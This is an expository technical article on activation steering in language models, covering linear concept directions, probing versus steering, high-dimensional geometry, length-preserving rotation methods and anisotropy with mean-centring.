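# Whether high-dimensional latent geometry undermines linear concept directions used for steering

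## Concept directions and additive steering

Activation steering changes a neural network's output by adding a fixed vector, a list of numbers, to its internal state while it runs. It needs no retraining. Researchers use it mostly on language models, for instance to make text more positive or less toxic, and on image generators, for instance to add a smile to a face. The usual justification is that networks store concepts as directions in the space of their internal states, so adding a vector in the "positive sentiment" direction makes the output more positive.

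A model's latent space often has thousands of dimensions, and intuitions from two or three dimensions fail there. Random vectors all have about the same length, and almost any two of them are close to perpendicular. Some of these facts seem to undermine the idea of concept directions, while others seem to offer trivial explanations for the evidence supporting it.

### Activations and the residual stream

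A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one activation per token at every layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer does not replace the activation that it receives. It adds to it. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The residual stream is the running total of their outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as a sum, which in simplified notation is

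$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $x_0$ encodes the token itself and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of attention and feed-forward block in layer $k$. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that matters once a steering vector makes an activation longer.)

The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so adding a vector is a natural way to try to steer the model. A vector added at layer 10 enters the sum as another component's output would, and every later layer receives it. The residual stream also has no special coordinates, because no operation in the network singles out its individual numbers. A concept could therefore lie along any direction, so researchers look for directions rather than a single number that represents "positive".

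### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose a tiny network has activations of three numbers, and four film reviews produce these:

| Review | Sentiment | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "Loved it" | positive | (4, 5, 1) |
| "A fine evening" | positive | (2, 3, 3) |
| "Hated it" | negative | (1, 0, 3) |
| "A dull evening" | negative | (−1, 0, 1) |

The difference of means is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. Here that is (3, 4, 2) − (0, 0, 2) = (3, 4, 0). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit vector s = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a candidate concept direction for sentiment.

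A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a concept from activations. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. With s as the weights, the four reviews score 6.4, 3.6, 0.6 and −0.6, so a threshold of 2.5 sorts them correctly. Researchers usually fit the weights to labelled examples and test the probe on examples they held back.

Additive steering replaces an activation x with x + αs, where α is the strength. Steering "Hated it" with α = 5 gives (1, 0, 3) + (3, 4, 0) = (4, 4, 3), which raises the probe's score from 0.6 to 5.6, well into the positive range. Adding αs always raises the score along s by exactly α, whatever the rest of the network does, so testing whether steering worked requires looking at the output.

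### From word vectors to activation addition

The idea is older than transformers. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that in word vectors learned from text, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed offset stood for gender. The pattern was less consistent than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogy tests of this kind but below 30% on a larger test. By 2016, people working on image generators were shifting latents (their name for activations) along a direction that corresponds to smiling.

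In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to activations inside language models. Their method, activation addition, needs only two prompts to create a steering vector. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through a model, subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer, multiplied the result by a coefficient and added it as the model processed a new prompt. The model then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer of the 2019 model GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of completions used wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

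*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) points out that early steering work of this sort assumed that concepts are linear directions. The assumption spread along with the method, even though *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) and other studies found steering unreliable for many behaviours. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

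### The weak and the strong hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a weak form, in which some concepts are directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all are. Under the strong form, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions.

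Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, and later wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title. There are clear counterexamples to a literal "all". Some language models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions, and Csordás and colleagues found a recurrent network (an older design) that stores a token's position in layers, roughly like an onion's. These cases don't rule out "nearly all", which is hard to test because nobody has a complete list of the concepts in any network.

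The weak form, by contrast, is hard to refute, because anyone can dismiss a failure by replying that the concept tested was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name one model, one layer, one concept and one set of test data. Their best example is a network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which was trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%. A researcher who had tried only black and white might well have concluded that the network did not encode the board linearly.

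### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Sentiment is a linear direction in this model" can mean any of three things:

- a linear probe can read sentiment from the activations;
- adding some vector to the activations changes the sentiment of the output;
- one particular direction is the network's representation of sentiment.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) draws a similar three-way distinction between measuring a concept, intervening on it, and finding that all pairs such as king and queen differ along one shared line. In his talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) said that these three have no obvious connection to begin with. Park, Choe and Veitch prove that they are connected under the causal inner product, a particular way of measuring angles, but the proof covers only a model's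 last layer.

In the film review example, a direction can separate positive from negative reviews and still be useless for steering. Suppose the later layers of the tiny network produce a positive sentence whenever the second number exceeds 2, regardless of the first number. A probe that uses only the first number still sorts all four reviews correctly (4 and 2 against 1 and −1), but adding any multiple of (1, 0, 0) doesn't change the output because the later layers don't use the sentiment information in that number.

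Steering along s changes the sentiment in this network because s raises the second number. Steering along (0, 1, 0) also changes it, as does steering along (−0.6, 0.8, 0), even though that vector pushes the first number the wrong way. Success with s is therefore no evidence that s is *the* sentiment direction.

A vector can also steer a concept along a direction that a probe can't use to detect that concept. The third number takes the values 1 and 3 in both classes and carries no information about sentiment. If a later layer produced the word "wonderful" whenever that number exceeded 10, adding (0, 0, 10) would make every output sound positive.

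Real networks show some of the same gaps. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A linear probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. Liu then tried 29 steering set-ups on 1,273 questions, and the model's accuracy barely changed. The same code could steer refusals, so a bug is an unlikely explanation. However, the probe's signal was weak, since always guessing the more common kind of error scores 66.7%. Liu cites a stronger case, a 2026 study of medical triage by Basu and colleagues. There the internal signal for a hazard scored 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but four kinds of intervention failed to use it.

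Probing and steering can favour different directions even when both succeed. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, and in all six combinations the best direction for probing was not the best one for steering. Similarly, *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that a classifier may separate classes in a vision model even when no consistent direction changes one class into another.

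Part of the reason is that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes this point by considering a change of coordinates. If we record the first number of every film review in units one tenth the size, 4 becomes 40, and the difference of means changes from (3, 4, 0) to (30, 4, 0). To give the same scores as before, the probe's weights must change from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0.06, 0.8, 0). The two vectors were parallel in the old units but point in quite different directions in the new ones, although the reviews have not changed.

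The strongest claim, that one direction *is* the concept, has the least direct support. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues warn that steering refusal does not make this direction its only or complete representation. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and proposes that such directions track the model's probabilities over possible answers, and correspond to a concept only to the extent that the researcher's labels match those probabilities.

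### Concentration of measure

Concentration of measure is the tendency of lengths, angles and other smooth quantities to be nearly constant across random points in high-dimensional space. Vectors whose coordinates are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 show this tendency.

Random vectors have nearly equal length in high dimensions. In three dimensions, the standard deviation of their lengths is about 42% of the average. In 4,096 dimensions, the average length is 64 and the standard deviation is about 1% of that.

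In a high-dimensional space, two random vectors are usually nearly orthogonal, or perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they point the same way. For random pairs, the cosine averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096. About 95% of random pairs in 4,096 dimensions are within two degrees of perpendicular.

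A function whose value changes by no more than its input moves is nearly constant across random points on a high-dimensional sphere. On a sphere of radius 1 in 4,096 dimensions, its standard deviation is at most about 1/64. This bound applies to the score of a probe with unit-length weights, provided the weights were chosen before seeing the points, because weights fitted afterwards can exploit chance patterns in the sample.

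All this depends on the effective dimension, the number of directions that carry much of the variance, which can be far below the number of coordinates. For example, dots on a sheet of paper in a room have three coordinates each but vary in only two directions. If a layer with 4,096 coordinates spread its activations evenly over ten directions around zero, and hardly at all over the others, the lengths of the activations would vary by about 23% and the cosines between activations by about 0.32, which is much closer to everyday space than to the textbook picture.

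Concentration is one of several geometric effects that bear on steering, and each raises its own question:

- If natural activations at a layer have nearly equal lengths, does x + αs have a length that the later layers never received in training?
- If activations spread much further along some directions than others, does the difference of means follow the concept or the spread?
- If random vectors are nearly perpendicular anyway, what does it show when two concept vectors are? And does the same fact shield other concepts from a push along s?
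- Some plane separates the four film reviews under any assignment of labels, sensible or not, because four points that do not lie in one plane always allow it. With thousands of dimensions and fewer examples than that, how much can a probe's success reveal about where a concept lies?
- If a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap. How far does a push along one disturb the others?
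- If the activations for a concept lie along a curve, where does a straight push take them?

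## How adding a vector changes an activation's length and angle

Adding a steering vector turns an activation towards the concept direction and changes its length, possibly to one that the later layers never received in training. Researchers working on image generators encountered this problem before activation addition existed. Their case is easier to analyse because they know exactly how long a natural latent is.

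### Why random vectors have nearly equal lengths

Many image generators start from a latent of independent bell-curve numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, which statisticians call a standard Gaussian vector. With d numbers, its squared length is

$$\|x\|^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_d^2$$

Each squared number has mean 1 and variance 2. The means add up to d and, because the numbers are independent, the variances add up to 2d. The squared length is therefore about d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). In 512 dimensions, the squared length is about 512, with a standard deviation of 32.

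If the length moves a small distance ε away from √d, the squared length moves by about 2√d · ε. A standard deviation of √(2d) in the squared length therefore corresponds to √(2d) / (2√d) = 1/√2, or about 0.71, in the length. The d cancels, so the spread stays at about 0.7 in any number of dimensions, while the typical length grows as √d. In 512 dimensions, the typical length is 22.6 and nearly all samples fall between 20.5 and 24.8.

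Nearly all latents thus lie in a thin shell around the origin. Random draws almost never land near zero, even though the all-zeros latent has the highest probability density, because there is far more space further out. Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) tried the all-zeros latent on an image generator in *Linear Combinations of Latents in Generative Models* and did not get a realistic image.

### Averaging latents in image generators

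Averaging two latents to blend their images gives a vector much shorter than a natural latent. If the two latents are independent and have 512 dimensions, each number in their midpoint has variance ¼ + ¼ = ½, so the squared length is about 256 and the length about 16. Natural latents have a mean length of 22.6 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the midpoint is more than nine standard deviations too short. The gap grows with the number of dimensions. Latents in Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used image generator, have 36,864 numbers and a typical length of 192. Their midpoints have length 136, nearly 80 standard deviations too short. In 2016 White attributed the implausible images that averaging produces, some of them plain green, to this mismatch.

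Adding a steering vector changes a latent's length much less than averaging does, and increases it rather than reducing it. If we add a vector of length 5 to a 512-dimensional latent, the squared length rises from about 512 to about 537 and the length from 22.6 to 23.2, which is within one standard deviation of the typical length. So the argument against averaging latents doesn't apply to additive steering of moderate strength.

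The usual repair for averaging is spherical interpolation, which follows the arc between two latents instead of the straight line. If θ is the angle between them and t runs from 0 to 1, the blend is

$$x(t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,x_1 + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,x_2$$

Independent latents are nearly perpendicular, so θ is close to 90° and sin θ is close to 1. The two weights are then almost exactly the cosine and sine of the same angle, so their squares add to about 1 and the squared length of the blend stays near d throughout the interpolation. At the midpoint, both weights are about 0.71, compared with 0.5 in linear interpolation.

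Spherical interpolation works for two latents with mean zero. Bodin and colleagues wanted a rule for any weighted sum y = w₁x₁ + … + w_K x_K, for instance the average of ten latents. If the latents are independent Gaussian vectors with mean μ and covariance Σ, then y has mean aμ and covariance bΣ, where a is the sum of the weights and b the sum of their squares. Their correction undoes both changes:

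$$z = \frac{y}{\sqrt{b}} + \left(1 - \frac{a}{\sqrt{b}}\right)\mu$$

The result z has mean μ and covariance Σ, like a newly sampled latent. When μ is zero, the correction divides by √b. For a midpoint, b is ½, so the correction multiplies the length by 1.41, from 16 to 22.6. For an average of 25 latents, it multiplies the length by 5.

They tested it on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with ImageNet photographs. They ran the generator backwards to find a latent that reproduces each photograph, then blended latents from the same class of object and checked whether a classifier still recognised the class.

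| Method | Accuracy, two latents | Accuracy, 3 to 25 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted average | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| Spherical interpolation | 64.6% | (two latents only) |
| Average rescaled to length √d | (not in this test) | 44.6% |
| Bodin and colleagues' correction | 67.4% | 46.3% |

Rescaling the plain average to length √d alone raised accuracy from 0.3% to 44.6%. So the wrong length caused most of the failure in this setting, and the more careful correction improved accuracy only slightly more.

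A latent can have the right length and still work badly. A latent in which every number equals 1 has a typical length, but neither of the two generators that Bodin and colleagues tried could make a realistic image from a constant latent. Some of the latents they recovered from photographs had a subtler form of this defect. They reproduced their own photographs well but tended to blend badly, and a statistical test showed that their numbers did not follow the bell curve.

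### The length and angle of a steered activation

Nobody chose the distribution of a language model's activations, so no formula gives their proper length. What addition does to them is still simple geometry. Let r be the length of an activation x and c the cosine of the angle between x and the concept direction s. We can split x into a part along s, of length rc, and a part perpendicular to s, of length r√(1 − c²). Adding αs changes the first part to rc + α and leaves the second alone. By Pythagoras, the new length and the new cosine are

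$$\|x+\alpha s\| = \sqrt{r^2 + 2\alpha r c + \alpha^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{rc+\alpha}{\sqrt{r^2 + 2\alpha r c + \alpha^2}}$$

In the film review example, "Hated it" had the activation (1, 0, 3), with length 3.2 and a cosine of 0.19 with the sentiment direction. Steering with α = 5 moved it to (4, 4, 3), which raised the cosine to 0.87 but also doubled the length to 6.4.

The formulas are simplest when x starts out perpendicular to s, so that c = 0. The new length is then √(r² + α²), and the cosine is γ = α/√(r² + α²). Since 1 − γ² = r²/(r² + α²), reaching cosine γ multiplies the length by 1/√(1 − γ²).

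| Cosine γ reached | Angle to s | Strength α needed | Length multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.10 r | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 73° | 0.31 r | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.58 r | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 0.98 r | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 2.06 r | 2.29 |

Weak steering barely changes the activation's length. When the steered activation has a cosine of 0.3 with the added vector, it is 5% longer than the original, which is within the natural variation for many models. At a cosine of 0.7 it is 40% longer, and the length rises steeply beyond that.

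An activation that starts at some other cosine c and is steered to cosine γ ends up √((1 − c²)/(1 − γ²)) times as long, because steering doesn't change the part perpendicular to the concept direction. Steering can therefore shorten an activation too. If x starts pointing slightly away from the concept, with c = −0.3, it is about 5% shorter when it becomes perpendicular and returns to its original length when the cosine reaches +0.3.

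To reach a chosen cosine γ, the part along s must end up γ/√(1 − γ²) times as long as the perpendicular part. It starts at rc, so the strength needed is the difference:

$$\alpha = \gamma r\sqrt{\frac{1-c^2}{1-\gamma^2}} - rc$$

The required α is proportional to the activation's length r, so a fixed α turns short activations further than long ones. If two activations are perpendicular to s and have lengths 30 and 60, steering with α = 30 gives the first a cosine of 0.71 with s and the second a cosine of 0.45. Activations also tend to get longer from layer to layer, so a strength that works well at layer 10 may have almost no effect at layer 25. This is one reason people who use additive steering spend so much time tuning α.

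### Steering by rotation

Several recent methods avoid the problem by setting the angle directly and keeping the length fixed. They assume that an activation's direction encodes concepts and that its length carries no information about them.

Part of the case for this comes from the architecture. Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Angular Steering* that Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all rescale activations before each attention module and feed-forward block. The rescaling step, RMSNorm, divides the activation by the root mean square of its numbers and then multiplies each number by a fixed weight. If we double an activation, the next block still receives the same input.

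The longer an activation is, the less later layers can change its direction, because the residual stream is not rescaled between blocks. Each block normalizes the input it reads, but adds its output to the running total at full length. If we double an activation, the next block computes the same output as before, and this output turns the doubled total only about half as far.

Angular Steering picks one fixed plane for the whole model. The concept direction spans it together with a second direction, the one along which the concept directions from different layers vary most. The method splits an activation h into its part p in the plane and the rest, and replaces p with a vector of the same length at a chosen angle θ:

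$$h' = h - p + \|p\|\,u_\theta$$

where $u_\theta$ is the unit vector in the plane at that angle. Running θ through a full circle takes the model from more of a behaviour to less of it and back. The method has a built-in ceiling, because the cosine with s can't exceed the share of the activation's length that lies in the plane. An adaptive version rotates only the activations that already point towards the concept. Vu and Nguyen needed it for small models, since without it two models with 3 billion parameters produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles.

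Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, rotate in the same plane but only at layers where the average activations of the two classes fall on opposite sides of zero along the concept direction. They report steadier output than Angular Steering, and they attribute this partly to preserving length, which they claim Angular Steering does not do. In fact, Angular Steering does preserve length, because it replaces the part of the activation in the plane with one of equal length and leaves the rest unchanged, so by Pythagoras the total length stays the same. Dang and Ngo prove that the formula above can change a vector even at θ = 0 and conclude that it must change the length, but two different vectors can have the same length. The improvement must therefore have another cause, possibly the choice of layers or the fact that Selective Steering turns every activation *by* the same angle, whereas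 Angular Steering turns them all *to* the same angle.

*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) uses the spherical interpolation formula from image generation to rotate each activation along the arc from its own direction to s, then restores its original length. Because the plane of rotation contains the activation itself, the rotation can give it any cosine with s. A gate leaves a token's activation unchanged if it already points towards s, and turns it further the more it points the opposite way.

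You et al. tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised the average of three multiple-choice scores from 38.2 to 53.2, while two additive methods reached 40.5 and 42.0. On open-ended answers, it raised a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 48.2 to 54.6, while one additive method lowered that score to 40.3 and the other raised it to 49.7.

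These gains are large, but they may not come from preserving the activation's length, because the method also differs from addition in its gate and in how far it turns each token's activation. You et al. compared addition with an ungated rotation and still found rotation ahead by 8 to 10 points. But they matched the two by how much each reduced the effective rank of the activations (roughly, the number of directions in use), which does not guarantee that both turned the activations by the same angle.

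Strong steering also made answers less useful when the activations' length was kept fixed. You et al. rotated activations in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B by increasing amounts without changing their length. At the maximum rotation, judge models rated 97% of answers truthful but only 12% informative, down from 96% informative without steering.

Sadeghi and Becker found that the best directions for probing and for steering differ. When they repeated their test with a gated rotation in place of addition, the difference remained wherever they could make the comparison. The length change that comes with addition is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

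### How much lengths vary in language models

At first, there was little direct evidence for the premise. You et al. found that the average activation lengths for true and false answers differed by less than 1% at a given layer. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the length of the last token's activation varies from question to question. The standard deviation was between 2.5% and 7.3% of the average in four models, so they treat activations as points on a sphere. Both measurements used TruthfulQA, so they cover only one kind of short question and answer.

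The most careful test so far is *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026). It studies seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and measures activation lengths on ten collections of text, including web pages, scientific articles, news and code. All the figures below are for a layer three quarters of the way through each model.

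For the last token of a prompt, activation lengths varied by 6% to 9% in the Llama and Qwen models. That is a fairly narrow spread, although the lengths of standard Gaussian vectors with as many dimensions as Llama-3.1-8B's activations would vary by only 1.1%. In Gemma-2-9B, lengths varied by 53%, so its activations do not lie in a thin shell. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma's extra normalisation step after each block causes this variation.

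The variation in length also depends on which tokens one counts. For generated tokens, the ones steering usually changes, it was 11% to 16% in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, 21% in Gemma, and 90% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. For all the tokens of a prompt, it was 100% or more in every model. In Llama and Qwen, much of this comes from the first token, whose activation is far longer than the rest. Because activations have no common length, a rotation method has to preserve the length of each one.

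Activation lengths can vary a great deal without carrying any information about a concept. To test whether they carry such information, Aparin and Gaintseva trained three linear probes for each model on each of four datasets (one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment). The first probe read the raw activations, the second read activations rescaled to length 1, and the third read only the length.

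| Model and dataset | Raw activation | Rescaled to length 1 | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, truthfulness | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sentiment (SST-2) | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, sentiment (SST-2) | 71.6% | 71.0% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, toxicity | 83.9% | 84.5% | 47.1% |

In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, discarding the length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The length-only probes scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing, including on Gemma. The premise therefore holds up well for these concepts, although a linear probe on length alone can only detect that one class's activations tend to be longer than the other's. It would miss a concept that made activations either unusually long or unusually short.

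However, this premise is about reading a concept. A probe can't show whether changing an activation's length affects the model's output, because testing that requires an intervention.

### Steering to the same angle at different lengths

Aparin and Gaintseva compared two ways of steering activations to the same angle that differ only in the resulting length. Both point the activation along γs + √(1 − γ²)v, where v is the unit vector along the part of the activation perpendicular to s. Spherical steering keeps the activation's original length r. Matched addition uses the formula above to compute the α that reaches exactly this direction for each token, and keeps the resulting length.

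They judged the damage by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and reported it as a multiple of the unsteered model's. At small angles the two methods did about equally well. With strong steering, matched addition, which lets the activation's length grow, usually had much lower perplexity than the method designed to preserve length. It also usually kept more of the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The two methods' effects on the target concept were similar on average.

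Next they multiplied the activation's length in spherical steering by a factor β between 0.9 and 1.2, without changing its direction. The table gives the average perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered level.

| Target cosine γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
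| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At γ = 0.7, making the activation 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, and this length was the best of the four in all 70 runs. Scores on the target concept varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across the four lengths.

The 1.8-fold reduction takes perplexity from 152 times the normal level to 84 times, and a model at either level is of no practical use. At γ = 0.3, where the output is still reasonable, length hardly matters. There is also little reason to steer harder, because with the original length, the score on the target concept rose by 6.0 points at γ = 0.3, 6.7 at 0.5 and only 3.5 at 0.7.

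Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's length limits how much information it can hold, so a strong concept crowds out the rest unless the activation grows. That can't be quite right, because RMSNorm gives the next block the same input at either length. Any effect of length must come from how the activation combines with what later layers add to the residual stream. Rotating a perpendicular activation to γ = 0.7 shrinks its non-concept part to 71% of its original size, while later layers still add outputs of the usual size. Making the rotated activation 20% longer brings that part back to 86%. Addition leaves it at 100%, which is why the activation ends up 40% longer. On this reading, rotation does harm by shrinking the non-concept part, and the extra length from addition is a side effect of preserving it. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

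These results are a problem for both strict length preservation and steering with a single additive coefficient. Length preservation fixes β at 1, which was the best choice only at γ = 0.1, where it made almost no difference. A single coefficient sets angle and length together, and does so differently for each token. Aparin and Gaintseva recommend choosing angle and length separately.

In contrast, *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) reports that rotation protects better than a matched additive update when steering models away from several kinds of harmful content. This result and the perplexity result could both be right, because protection against harmful prompts is a different measure from perplexity.

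Aparin and Gaintseva also steered all tokens with one fixed α, once keeping the resulting length and once restoring the original length, and found almost no difference. Perplexity rose far more when they turned every token's activation by the same fixed angle, which also preserves length. The reason may be that disturbing the first token, whose activation is very long, breaks the model. A fixed α barely turns that activation, whereas a fixed angle turns it as far as any other. Nobody seems to have checked this by leaving the first token unsteered.

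The study is also limited because it steered at a single layer in each model, always along the difference of means, and tested only fairly simple concepts. It tried only four values of β, and the largest worked best for strong steering, so the optimum may well be higher. It gives no rule for choosing a length in a new model.

Angle and length together don't determine what steering does. Aparin and Gaintseva held both fixed and tilted the perpendicular part of the activation by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by a little over 20% on average. The increase was 15% to 21% for tilts in a random direction and 32% to 43% for tilts in a direction along which activations naturally vary a lot, with only two runs of each kind.

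## Anisotropy: when activations spread unequally across directions

The predictions of thin shells and nearly perpendicular vectors assume that activations spread evenly around zero, but activations in trained networks usually don't. This is called anisotropy, and it can take two forms. The average activation may lie far from zero, so that all activations lean the same way, or activations may vary much more along some directions than others. A layer can have either property without the other, and the two cause different problems for steering.

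### A mean far from zero

Write each activation as x = μ + z, where μ is the mean over all inputs and z is the part specific to one input, with mean zero and covariance Σ. For two independent activations x and y, the inner product x·y averages ‖μ‖², because the input-specific parts cancel on average. The squared length averages ‖μ‖² + tr Σ, where tr Σ is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. The cosine is the inner product divided by the two lengths, so if lengths don't vary too much,

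$$\text{average cosine} \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$$

If the average cosine between two activations is 0.75, the shared mean accounts for three quarters of the squared length, and everything that distinguishes one input from another accounts for the remaining quarter. Two random activations are then about 41 degrees apart instead of 90.

When activations vary in length, their average cosine exactly equals the squared length of their mean after each is rescaled to length 1. A clearly positive average cosine therefore always means that the rescaled activations share a direction.

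The average cosine between activations can be high in real models. Ethayarajh reported in 2019 that almost any two words have nearly parallel activations in the last layer of GPT-2. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer of every speech model they tried.

The average cosine does not detect unequal variance. If μ is zero, the average cosine is also zero, even when all activations lie along a single line with half pointing each way.

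### Vectors built from one class alone

A shared mean drops out of a difference of means, since (μ + a) − (μ + b) = a − b. It doesn't hurt a linear probe either, because the threshold absorbs it. Nor does it affect the act of adding αs, which moves an activation by the same amount wherever zero happens to be. (Rotation methods are different, because they measure angles from zero.)

Anisotropy becomes a problem when someone has examples of a concept but no natural opposite, and uses the average activation on those examples as the steering vector. In the film review example, the positive reviews average (3, 4, 2) and the negative ones (0, 0, 2). Suppose every review had an extra 20 in the third number, which carries no information about sentiment. The difference of means would still be (3, 4, 0), but the positive average would become (3, 4, 22), whose cosine with the sentiment direction is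 only 0.22. Steering with that average would mostly push activations in the direction they all share.

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, proposed removing the shared mean. They average the activations on the target examples and subtract the average over a sample of general training text. If the general sample has the same shared mean, this leaves only the part specific to the target.

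They built vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL and listed the words whose output vectors had the largest inner product with each. Without centring, all three vectors gave the same five words: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, the fantasy list included "enchanted" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "triumph". The uncentred vectors evidently consisted almost entirely of the mean they shared.

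Centring also improved steering in tests by Jorgensen and colleagues. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they tested vectors meant to trigger a task, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, average accuracy over six tasks was 45.7% with centring and 29.2% without. Most of the gain came from two tasks, country to capital and English to French. In a separate test on GPT-2 Small, they used a vector built from "loving" text to steer continuations of toxic comments. The continuations were less toxic with the centred vector than with the uncentred one, and the centred vector also did better than activation addition with "Love" and "Hate".

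Jorgensen and colleagues looked for evidence that differences in anisotropy between layers predicted the gain from centring, but did not find it. At some layers of GPT-J, centring didn't help at all. This leaves a gap in the explanation, because if a large shared mean is the problem, centring should help most in the layers where the mean is largest.

Later methods also subtract a mean activation, but they use a different reference point. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method by Cyberey and colleagues that subtracts the mean activation on neutral prompts before comparing two contrasting concepts. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues subtract the average of many classes' means. They tested this on AxBench, a benchmark of steering towards many different concepts, against a plain difference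 of means that uses one concept-free class as the reference. Their version scored higher in all three models, by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 2.

Removing the shared mean can't explain that gain, because the mean cancels in both methods. The gain more likely comes from the reference class. Any single set of neutral texts has quirks of topic and style, and a difference of means includes them with the sign reversed. Averaging over many classes reduces their effect.

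### Unequal variance and effective dimension

In the other kind of anisotropy, activations vary more around their mean in some directions than in others. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) measured the variance of each coordinate just before the output step in small models with one, two and four layers, and found the variances very unequal. Whitening, a linear change of coordinates that equalises variances and removes correlations, made them much more even.

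A convenient summary is the effective dimension,

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

In the coordinates where Σ is diagonal, this is the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares. It equals d when all d variances are equal and 1 when all the variance lies along one direction.

Suppose one direction holds half the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally. If the total variance is 1, the large direction's variance squared is 0.25, and the squared variances of all the others add up to about 0.00006. The effective dimension is 1 divided by the sum of these squares, or about 4. It would still be about 4 with a million coordinates.

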